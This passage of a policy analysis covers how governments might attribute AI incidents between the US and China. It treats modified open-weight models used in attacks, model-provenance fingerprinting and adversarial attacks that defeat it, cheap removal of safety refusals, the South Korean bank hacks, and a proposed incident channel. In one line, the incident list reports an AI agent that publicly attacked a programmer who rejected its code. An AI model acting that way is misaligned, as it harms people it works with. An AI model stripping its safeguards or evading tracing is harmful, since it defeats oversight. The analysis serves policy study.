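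Diplomacy would probably influence which one it used. Stan reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the September advisory on distillation as unfounded accusations and smears. The version in Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) is milder. In it, the spokeswoman appeals to the common understandings the two presidents had reached. The leaders met later that month. One reply is weak evidence, but it is consistent with China's silence about the American government after the July breach.

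| Prediction | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| After a Chinese company's accident in the US, Beijing defends the company | Its replies in April, July and September 2026 | Fairly firm |
| American officials stress that the company is Chinese | The accusations about distillation | Fairly firm, though these concerned deliberate acts |
| Americans are readier to retaliate than after a British accident | Surveys about attacks | Plausible, but untested for accidents |
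| Washington rejects the claim of an accident | Reasoning about motives | Conjecture |
| After an American company's accident in China, state media stress that the AI is American | Coverage of the July breach | Fairly firm |
| Beijing accuses the US government of directing it | The March remarks and the August essay | Conjecture |

In either case, it could happen that nobody confesses and neither government is sure what happened. This may be the most likely outcome, because a company that fears sanctions or its own government has a strong reason to say nothing. What happened in July is a poor guide to such a situation, because OpenAI expected investigations and lawsuits but did not have to worry that the United States would treat it as an arm of a foreign power.

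### Ties between company and state

Suspicion on each side has some basis. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and the US Commerce Department put Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, on an export blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military to modernise. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. Such ties would rarely make a government legally responsible for a company's accident, but they can easily lead the public to believe that the company was acting for the state.

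Companies act on these suspicions too. In September 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, wherever they were based. It argued that they could use its models to build applications that would eventually serve hostile military and intelligence agencies, as Li reported in the Chinese-language Global Times. An executive said the rule might apply to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Anthropic based the ban on what the Chinese government might one day make these companies do, and did not claim that each of them was working for Chinese intelligence. After an accident, someone who reasons this way would suspect the Chinese state before seeing any evidence that it was involved.

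An American company can point to public disagreements with its government as evidence of independence. The Trump administration blocked Anthropic's models in June 2026, senators of both parties investigated OpenAI, and California took OpenAI to court. These disputes make it harder to believe that OpenAI does whatever Washington wants, though they don't prove that it would refuse a secret request from an intelligence agency. Chinese companies also disagree with their government, but seldom openly, so an American official has much less evidence for judging whether a company there acted alone.

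The same disagreements can count against the United States in another way. A government that can stop a model's release within days has considerable power over its developers. If the agent in Shanghai had used a model that Washington had reviewed a month earlier, Chinese officials could ask why the review had not covered internal tests. They would then be accusing the United States of poor supervision, a less serious charge than attack and a much easier one to support.

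Governments can also strengthen the suspicion by speaking for their companies. When China's commerce ministry defends Moonshot, it may only be doing what governments everywhere do for important industries. The Trump administration, for example, has often defended American technology companies against European fines. But foreigners who already doubt Moonshot's independence will probably take an official defence as further proof of a connection. After a real accident, the ministry would do better to let the company publish its logs and answer the first questions itself, though this may be hard for officials who have called every previous accusation a smear.

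## Harm done with modified open-weight models

OpenAI and Anthropic could explain their incidents because they had records of what their models did. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records for other people's copies and can't recall them. Closed models are much easier to control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US government blocked two of Anthropic's models in June by requiring a Commerce Department licence to give any foreigner access to them. Anthropic couldn't check every customer's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. No government could do that to a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

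### One model and four countries

Suppose a company in China trains a model called Heron and publishes its weights. An anonymous user modifies Heron so that it no longer refuses to attack computers, renames it and uploads it to an American website that hosts models. A gang in country C downloads the altered model, connects it to software that lets it run commands, and uses it to shut down the ambulance dispatch system in country A. The gang demands a ransom, and the dispatchers work from paper maps for two days.

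| Link | What investigators could learn | Who could have prevented the harm | State that people might blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and release in China | The developer's name, the release date, any published safety tests | The company or its regulators | China |
| Alteration, place unknown | That someone removed the refusals, and perhaps an account name | The modifier | None, until someone identifies the modifier |
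| Hosting in the United States | The upload date, the account, some download records | The website, if it understood what the file was for | The United States |
| Operation in C | The rented servers, the ransom payments | The gang, or C's police | C |
| Dispatch system in A | The commands and the software flaw | The ambulance service, by fixing the flaw | A itself |

The Chinese company could foresee that someone would misuse Heron, but it couldn't know who would do so or against whom. Removing safeguards is cheap. Doing so for the newest model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu) takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China. Heron's developer could have delayed the release or made the model worse at breaking into computers, but once it had published the weights, it couldn't stop this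 gang.

Whoever modified the model may have meant no harm. A researcher might need a model that won't refuse to examine malicious code, as Hugging Face's staff did in July, and publish an unrestricted copy to help others. That copy would be one of a great many altered models on the American website. If the website deleted the file after the attack, the gang would still have its copy.

C's police were in the best position to arrest the gang, so A has a reasonable complaint against C if they ignored earlier warnings. But A's investigators may well identify the model before they identify the gang, because criminals leave files and settings on rented servers. Before anyone mentions C, newspapers could be reporting that Chinese AI stopped A's ambulances.

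### Tracing a model's ancestry

Investigators can often tell which model an altered copy came from. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights end up largely unrelated. A modified copy starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them. To compare two models, investigators can treat their weights as lists of numbers, *w* and *v*, and calculate the cosine similarity, *w*·*v* / (|*w*||*v*|). The score is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If a modifier makes random changes a tenth as large as the weights, the score falls only to 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995. Two unrelated lists of a million numbers would usually score within 0.002 of zero.

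A modifier can defeat this test by shuffling the model's internal units, which scrambles the lists without changing how the model behaves. Spectral methods avoid this problem by comparing the main patterns in each table of weights. The strengths of these patterns, known as singular values, don't depend on the order of the rows and columns. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses the strengths and directions of the patterns to distinguish models with a common parent from models in the same series and from unrelated ones.

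Investigators who can only send a model questions have to compare its answers with those of its suspected parent. A derived model often inherits fine details of its parent's behaviour that a separately trained model is unlikely to reproduce, as *Stemma* (2026) explains. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) used more than 600 models to test whether a suspect model agreed with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models did. Of the models the test identified as descendants, 90 to 95% were, and it found 80 to 90% of all the descendants. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading ones. Wrongly identifying a parent in 5 to 10% of positive results may be tolerable for a first step in a licensing dispute, but it is an uncomfortably high error rate for a diplomatic protest.

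The more people change a model, the harder it is to trace. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that long further training and structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a model, can alter the weights enough to weaken the comparison. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which identifies a model by what happens inside it when it refuses a harmful request. This fingerprint survives ordinary fine-tuning, compression and merging with other models, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training, the first thing a criminal would want to remove.

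Most tests also involve people who weren't trying to hide anything. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), which *modelDNA* (2026) cites, describes attacks designed to defeat ten published fingerprinting methods. The attacks evaded all ten and left the models useful.

The evidence investigators hold limits which methods they can use. As *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, some methods need only the model's answers, others a record of its internal activity, and others the weights. If A's police have only network traffic, they can't properly use any of these methods until they seize a server or C's police give them a copy.

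Even a perfect trace would identify only Heron's developer. It would be very weak evidence of who attacked the ambulance service, because Chinese open-weight models are so widely used. Chen and colleagues cite a report that these models made up 41% of a year's downloads from Hugging Face. Suppose 41% of attackers outside China use Chinese models and attackers in China use nothing else. An investigator who had put the chance that the attacker was in China at 20% should raise it only to about 38% after tracing the model to a Chinese company. Even an attacker in China could be an ordinary criminal rather than someone working for the government.

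### The South Korean bank hacks

The closest real case began in late September 2026, when someone started breaking into South Korean banks and other financial companies. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that by mid-October the attacks had affected 16 companies and exposed about 100,000 personal records. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese program that looks for weaknesses in a network by attacking it, and ran it mainly with a model from DeepSeek. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and an American model, Grok 4.6, through Anthropic's Claude Code. It isn't clear whether the attacker had altered any of these models.

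CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October. It concluded with only moderate confidence that the attacker was likely a Chinese speaker who wanted money, and it named no known group. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that this conclusion was based on the use of ARTEX and some prompts in Chinese. The prompts seem to be the better evidence, since anyone could download ARTEX.

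Other clues were weaker. The attacker had asked Claude to write a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher who had studied in Guangdong, but had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. The main server was in Hong Kong, but Korean police warned that an IP address alone can't establish where an attacker is, and said most of the 28 addresses they had found were used to hide where the attack came from.

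The description became less careful as it spread. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reported the same findings, but its headline described a likely Chinese speaker as a Chinese hacker. Millions of Chinese speakers aren't citizens of China, and a citizen who robs foreign banks usually isn't working for the government.

South Korean officials focused on AI and the banks. President Lee Jae Myung stressed that AI had made hacking easy even for people without special skills (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The head of the financial regulator admitted that the government's early response had been inadequate. His agency found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 companies it reviewed, and a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the five largest commercial banks. In Washington, the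 House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee called the hacks an early warning about Chinese models. Korean politicians had to answer to the banks' customers, while the two US committees had been investigating Chinese models since April.

ARTEX's developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, stopped releasing public versions of the program and said it was for security testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Copies that people had already downloaded presumably still work.

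### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

In 2017, a leaked government hacking tool raised many of the same questions. The tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. Security researchers and former officials attribute it to the NSA, which reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of the tool, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

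On 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, ransomware that infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England. Six weeks later, EternalBlue also helped to spread NotPetya.

Governments mostly blamed the states whose hackers had used the tool. In December 2017 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed North Korea for WannaCry, which it denied. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018. In 2020 the EU sanctioned a North Korean company for supporting the attack, along with the Russian unit it held responsible for NotPetya.

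The leak of the NSA hacking tool used in WannaCry embarrassed the agency, but no government seems to have sanctioned the United States or claimed compensation from it. Two days after WannaCry appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, cited Microsoft when he named American intelligence as the original source of the malware. That November, the White House published the rules US agencies use to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it for their own use.

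Microsoft was also partly blamed, because it had at first given the fix for old systems such as Windows XP only to customers who paid for extended support. British auditors criticised the health service for failing to install available fixes. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were, so the people who published EternalBlue have escaped punishment for it.

If governments largely excused the maker of a hacking tool, they might also excuse the developer of a general-purpose model. But most of the governments that accused North Korea were American allies and had good reasons not to quarrel with Washington. British ministers might have been much less forgiving if the tool that disrupted their hospitals had leaked from Russian military intelligence.

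The comparison fails in other ways. The NSA lost EternalBlue against its will, whereas a company publishes weights deliberately and, in most places, lawfully. This makes the developer more responsible for consequences it could foresee. The release also has a legitimate purpose, and most people who download the model will use it for ordinary work. The NSA is part of the American state, so a leak from it is a government's failure in a way that a private company's release isn't. And a single software fix protected computers against EternalBlue, while a capable model can keep finding new flaws.

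### Operator, developer or state

The case for blaming the operator is that the operator chose to do harm. Heron's developer and modifier had no plan to stop ambulances, and the gang could have used another model. Blaming everyone who supplied a tool would also spread responsibility very widely. In the Korean hacks, responsibility would fall on DeepSeek, Z.ai, Anthropic, the developer of Grok and whoever wrote ARTEX. But blaming only the operator does nothing to prevent the next attack if nobody can find the gang or C refuses to arrest it.

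Developers are easier to find, and one decision by a developer affects every copy. They can test a model before release, and if the tests show that it can break into computers without help, criminal use is foreseeable. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI company reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

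However, other developers may soon publish something equally capable. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious people. The sooner an equivalent model appears, the less harm the original release adds. Suppose criminals do $20 million of damage a month with Heron, and another company will publish an equally capable model in three months. Withholding Heron would have prevented about $60 million of damage, even if criminals go on using it for years. The developer's share of the harm is larger if its model is far ahead of the alternatives, or if its release leads competitors to publish sooner.

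Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the programs that let a model act on its own. A developer could release a fairly cautious model and still have little influence over the tools other people connect to it.

A state can be to blame if it encouraged the release or could have stopped it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee conclude that China promotes open-weight models to make other countries depend on them. They cite financial support from state investment funds and an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". A government that helps pay for a model and benefits from its spread can reasonably be expected to care what the model can do. The June directive to Anthropic shows that a determined government can stop a release, at least before the weights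 are public.

This argument would also apply to the United States, where companies publish weights too. Reflection AI, for example, released a large model called Beam in October 2026, and the House committees want the United States to offer a better alternative to the Chinese models. If publishing weights made a state answerable for every crime later committed with them, the United States would soon face claims of its own. Britain hesitated after Chernobyl because it had a similar worry about claims over acid rain. Under a narrower rule, a state would be to blame only if it knew that a particular release was unusually dangerous and did nothing. This is close to the duty of due diligence, and both governments could accept it more easily.

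### Who counts as the provider in Europe

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model, and takes on a developer's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original used, the cutoff is instead a third of a fixed threshold.

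Removing safeguards takes far less computation than that. Suppose Heron took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold is 10²⁵. A modifier with $5,000 might rent chips at $2 an hour each, with each chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That buys about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations. The threshold is nearly 3,000 times higher, so the modifier would not become a provider.

The rule sensibly spares small companies paperwork when they adapt a model to their own business. But it applies based on the size of the change, and even a small change can be dangerous. The Chinese company would remain Heron's provider. If it offered the model in the EU, it would have to assess and reduce the most serious risks, because the exemptions for open models don't cover models of this size. The anonymous modifier would probably ignore European rules anyway.

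### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model good enough to revive proposals in Washington to restrict Chinese AI. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, officials considered measures short of a ban, including limits on government purchases, cybersecurity warnings and adding more Chinese developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. The list is an imperfect tool for restricting Chinese AI, since Hugging Face used a Z.ai model to investigate the July breach when Z.ai was already on it.

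A ban would be hard to enforce because people can download the weights and run them privately, according to the headline of Uko (2026), *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. The start-ups that opposed a ban had commercial reasons. In letters sent on 22 July through a new group, the Little Tech Association, they warned that it would kill hundreds of young companies and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, and they asked for targeted safeguards instead (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said that American companies should be free to use Chinese models, though Nvidia sells the chips that many of those models run on.

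Supporters of restrictions can reasonably point to the experience with Huawei. Seven senators reminded the Commerce Department how much it had cost to remove the company's equipment from American networks, according to Lawfare. The House committees add that a model is harder to remove than a radio mast, because developers can rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues against both banning the models and ignoring their risks.

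By mid-October there was no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that a law for the 2026 fiscal year already barred the Pentagon, with some exceptions, from using DeepSeek and other AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Senate's proposal for the next year would extend the Pentagon's ban to "derivative models", those that get much of their weights or training from a restricted model. A separate House bill would stop the whole federal government from buying Chinese models or software built on them.

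The Senate's definition relies on ancestry tracing and so has the same weaknesses. It also covers distillation, so if Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot is right, applying the definition evenly could make Kimi K3 an American derivative. Anyone who blames China for harm done with altered copies of K3, merely because the copies descend from a Chinese model, would then have to give the United States some of the blame.

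None of these measures would have helped the ambulances in A much. A ban might have kept the altered Heron off an American website, but the gang could have downloaded it elsewhere. Restricting American use makes more sense as protection against hidden flaws and dependence on Chinese suppliers than as a way to stop foreign criminals.

### Would a licence make China easier to blame?

Governments have usually not restricted published weights. Just Security notes that the Biden administration's planned controls on exporting model weights covered only closed models. China may go a little further. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licences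 for open-source exports. ChinaTalk reported that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until China adopts a final list. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

The exemption would apparently cover Heron's weights if they were already public, but a new model might need a simplified licence before its first release, depending on the final text. If the ministry had licensed Heron, China would be easier to blame politically, because A's newspapers could print the licence and the name of the official who signed it. The legal effect would be smaller, because permission to publish a model doesn't make the company an arm of the state or the gang's attack an act of China.

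The information officials gathered while considering the licence would matter more. If their file contained tests showing that Heron could break into emergency services, China would have trouble arguing that it didn't know of the danger. A file showing careful tests and a reasonable decision could help to clear China. A simplified procedure may leave the ministry in an awkward position, because its signature would look like approval of something it knew little about.

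Governments might respond by having no licensing system for model releases, so that nobody could accuse them of having approved one. That would protect them from blame but make dangerous releases more likely. They would have less reason to avoid licensing if other states treated a proper review as evidence of care and blamed governments that did not review releases. China and the United States could agree on such a rule without settling who was responsible for any past attack, though each would have to trust the other's tests or find someone else to check them.

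## Investigating an incident before assigning blame

Rival governments already check each other's work after plane crashes. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention has set the rules for these investigations since 1951. Their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. If states investigated AI incidents this way, they might learn the cause before their leaders had committed to blaming someone.

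### How aviation separates cause from blame

The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, though it may hand the lead to another country. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the plane can each send a representative, who may examine the wreckage, see the evidence and suggest questions for witnesses. A country whose citizens died may send an expert with fewer rights. Participants have 60 days to comment on the draft report, and the leading country must either change the report in response or, if the participants wish, append their comments. An accused manufacturer's government can therefore have its objections published, but it can't block the report.

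Police and courts may still look for someone to punish, but they have to do it separately from the safety investigation, and the annex restricts their use of cockpit recordings and witness statements. A pilot who expects prosecution will tell investigators less, and the next crew may then repeat the mistake. But national authorities can release the recordings and statements if they judge that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

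The system works only partly between the United States and China, which have shared technical work but not a finding that might embarrass one of them. When a Boeing 737 of China Eastern Airlines crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, American experts helped the Chinese investigators read the flight recorders. Two months later, the Wall Street Journal reported a preliminary American assessment that someone in the cockpit had crashed the plane on purpose. By the third anniversary of the crash, China had not published a final report.

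For an AI incident, the harmed state would presumably lead the investigation, and the states of the developer, modifier and operator would take part. That would keep the evidence away from the suspect, though the suspect might think the investigation biased. The practical problem is knowing which states to invite, because an agent on a rented server has nothing like the registration painted on a plane. Gomez and colleagues point out that Annex 13 also covers near misses. Covering them would be useful for AI, because an agent that enters a hospital network and does no damage may have used the same flaw as one that shuts the hospital down.

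### Flight 17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, where the government was fighting separatists backed by Russia. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. Ukraine had the right to lead the investigation, but Russia was already accusing it of the attack, and within a week Ukraine handed the lead to the Dutch Safety Board. Malaysia, Ukraine, the United States, Britain, Australia and Russia took part. The fighting kept the board's investigators from reaching the wreckage for about four months.

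Their report, published in October 2015, identified the weapon as a Buk surface-to-air missile and narrowed the launch site to an area of 320 square kilometres. The board did not pinpoint the site because that was outside its mandate, but it still had many recommendations to make. Ukraine had good reason to close the airspace above the fighting but hadn't done so, and 160 airliners crossed the area on the day of the crash. Airlines needed to know this regardless of who had fired the missile.

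But leaving out the culprit didn't make the report neutral. Shooting down a plane is somebody's act, and the missile's type and direction leave few suspects. On the day the report came out, the Russian company that makes the Buk presented its own tests, which it said pointed to an older missile and a launch site under Ukrainian control. Russia had seen the draft and commented on it like the other participants, but this produced no agreement.

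Prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine ran a separate criminal investigation. Russia vetoed a UN tribunal in July 2015. In 2018 the prosecutors traced the missile launcher to a Russian army brigade, and the Dutch and Australian governments held Russia responsible. A Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence in 2022. In 2025, almost eleven years after the plane was shot down, the ICAO council found that Russia had violated Article 3 bis, the rule adopted after flight 007. ICAO, which also publishes Annex 13, therefore does assign blame, but through a different procedure from an Annex 13 investigation.

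The rules work worst when the country leading the investigation is itself responsible. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it, and then led the investigation, as Annex 13 entitled it to. Its report attributed the shootdown to a misaligned radar and mistakes by the missile crew. Canada's investigators complained that the report didn't explain why these had happened.

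### Investigators who name the culprit

Governments at first had separate bodies investigate whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria and who had used them. From 2014, a fact-finding mission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) established only whether such weapons had been used. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint body with the OPCW to establish who was responsible. The joint body blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. It closed after Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in autumn 2017. Governments later gave both questions to one organisation.

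No member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks, over Russia's objection that only the Security Council could do so. The Investigation and Identification Team, set up after the vote, decides whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone carried out an attack, a lower standard than a criminal court's. In April 2020 it held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017. Syria refused to cooperate, so the team relied on samples, interviews, satellite images and outside experts. A year later the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

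An international body can therefore name a culprit against the wishes of the accused and its most powerful ally. In Syria's case, however, this took three years, and the body could build on a treaty that Syria had joined. There is no such treaty on AI. If governments tried to create an attribution body through the Security Council, the United States and China, the countries it would most often have to investigate, could each veto it.

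One way to avoid the veto is to leave governments out of the investigation. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis et al., 2017), a RAND study funded by Microsoft, proposed a consortium to investigate major cyberattacks. Technical experts from companies and universities would work with specialists in law and policy. The consortium would investigate when a victim asked, publish its findings and methods so that others could check them, and leave any punishment to governments.

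The consortium would have trouble getting evidence. A victim can open its own records, but the consortium couldn't force a cloud company to hand over logs, and a suspect state could order its companies not to answer. The accused state would have no formal veto, but refusing to cooperate might block the investigation almost as effectively. Even if a company cooperates, outside investigators may see only part of the record, as METR's did at OpenAI.

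Intelligence secrecy makes this worse. The New York Times reported in 2015 that American officials were so sure North Korea had hacked Sony partly because the NSA had already broken into North Korean networks. A consortium without access to that intelligence would have had only the malware and the traffic. If the NSA had shared that intelligence with the consortium in confidence, the public would again have had to trust a conclusion it couldn't check.

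The consortium would also find it hard to be neutral. Many of the best-known security companies are American and sell to the US government, which in 2024 banned sales of software by their Russian competitor Kaspersky. The consortium would look Western without Russian and Chinese members, but it might never agree on anything important if it included them. Nobody appears to have set it up. The idea is still worth considering because a panel like this could test an accusation over several months, but it is poorly suited to the first few days.

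### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States has proposed something more modest to China, a way for the two countries to warn each other. President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). In talks in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the talks. The Chinese state news agency's account mentioned AI but not the proposal.

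The presidents approved the channel at the White House later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost the same.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
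| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both countries had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text doesn't use it. This difference probably doesn't matter yet, but after an embarrassing accident, an official could argue that a cheap agent running on an ordinary model wasn't "super intelligence", so nobody had to report the accident.

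According to the accounts Yang (2026) relies on in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, the channel is for now an open line between Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. Both men mainly handle economic policy. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at an earlier meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, to which the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an endorsement by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

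Neither the US nor China has publicly defined an incident. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, as of 17 November, it was also unclear who would staff the incident channel and what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Trump administration has also limited how far the talks can go. Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

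The Hugging Face breach can't have caused the decision to hold talks, and the participants gave other reasons for the channel. In May, two months before the breach, Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", and thought China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, according to a blog post, Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026). The same month, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the two countries needed to work together as leading AI powers. In September Bessent spoke of moving towards more transparency between the two. In November the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An analysis by Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, cites the breach as a reason to keep talking, but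 its writers didn't take part in the talks. The breach may have made an alert system seem more urgent, but that would be hard to establish without records of the negotiations.

Shortly before the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent confirmed that the two sides were setting up the channel but gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

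The main news afterwards was about weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). By early December, neither government appears to have announced a threshold, a staff or a first test for the incident channel.

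### Which incidents deserve an alert

Gomez and colleagues have drafted the kind of threshold the channel lacks. Their eight criteria form a series of gates:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. Did the AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once.
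4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach one of the top two of five levels of severity?
6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposes a weakness elsewhere?

An incident ends up in one of three groups: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is needed. The researchers applied the gates to ten incidents.

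| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Espionage with Claude Code; mass sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; Russian-linked websites planting propaganda in chatbots' training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
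| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody confirmed a role for AI; Israel's reported use of AI to select targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later attacked a school |

The researchers left out intent because, they argue, governments don't need to know it to decide whether to coordinate and can rarely establish it in the first hours. WHO's rules likewise require a country to report certain outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate. If the researchers are right, two rivals could agree that an incident is serious while disagreeing completely about who is to blame.

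The criteria depend on attribution more than this suggests. Nobody can know that a developer has lost control of an agent without knowing who the developer is. The agent that attacked the programmer prompted only an alert, and nobody had identified its operator or the model behind it. The July breach clearly met the third criterion once OpenAI came forward, but for the five days before that, Hugging Face couldn't have shown that any developer had lost control of an agent.

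Three of the five escalated incidents were operations that investigators had linked to China or Russia. The criteria call for international coordination in those cases but don't specify whether to include the suspected state. Excluding military systems would also remove some of the incidents that two armed rivals most need to discuss. The researchers chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, with no independent set of correct answers, so the test is better for finding gaps in the criteria than for measuring their accuracy. Rewording the criteria can't fix one gap they found, which is that developers usually see a danger first but have the least incentive to report it.

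A line between two rivals may not need most of the eight gates. A short list would be enough to begin with: stolen weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, a developer's loss of control, and an agent inside critical infrastructure when nobody yet knows whose it is.

### The first 72 hours

Suppose the agent is in the computers of nine hospitals in state A and is working from rented servers in three countries, including A's rival, B. Bessent described the US-China channel as a way for a government to report a serious incident involving its own models. The 1986 notification convention likewise requires the country where an accident happens to warn others. In this case A, the victim, knows first, and B's government may know nothing. A therefore needs to be able to ask B for help without accusing it.

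| Hours | What A can share | What A should hold back | What A risks | What B risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | That an incident is under way, and that A accuses nobody | Which emergency systems still work | B learns that A is vulnerable | A slow reply looks like guilt |
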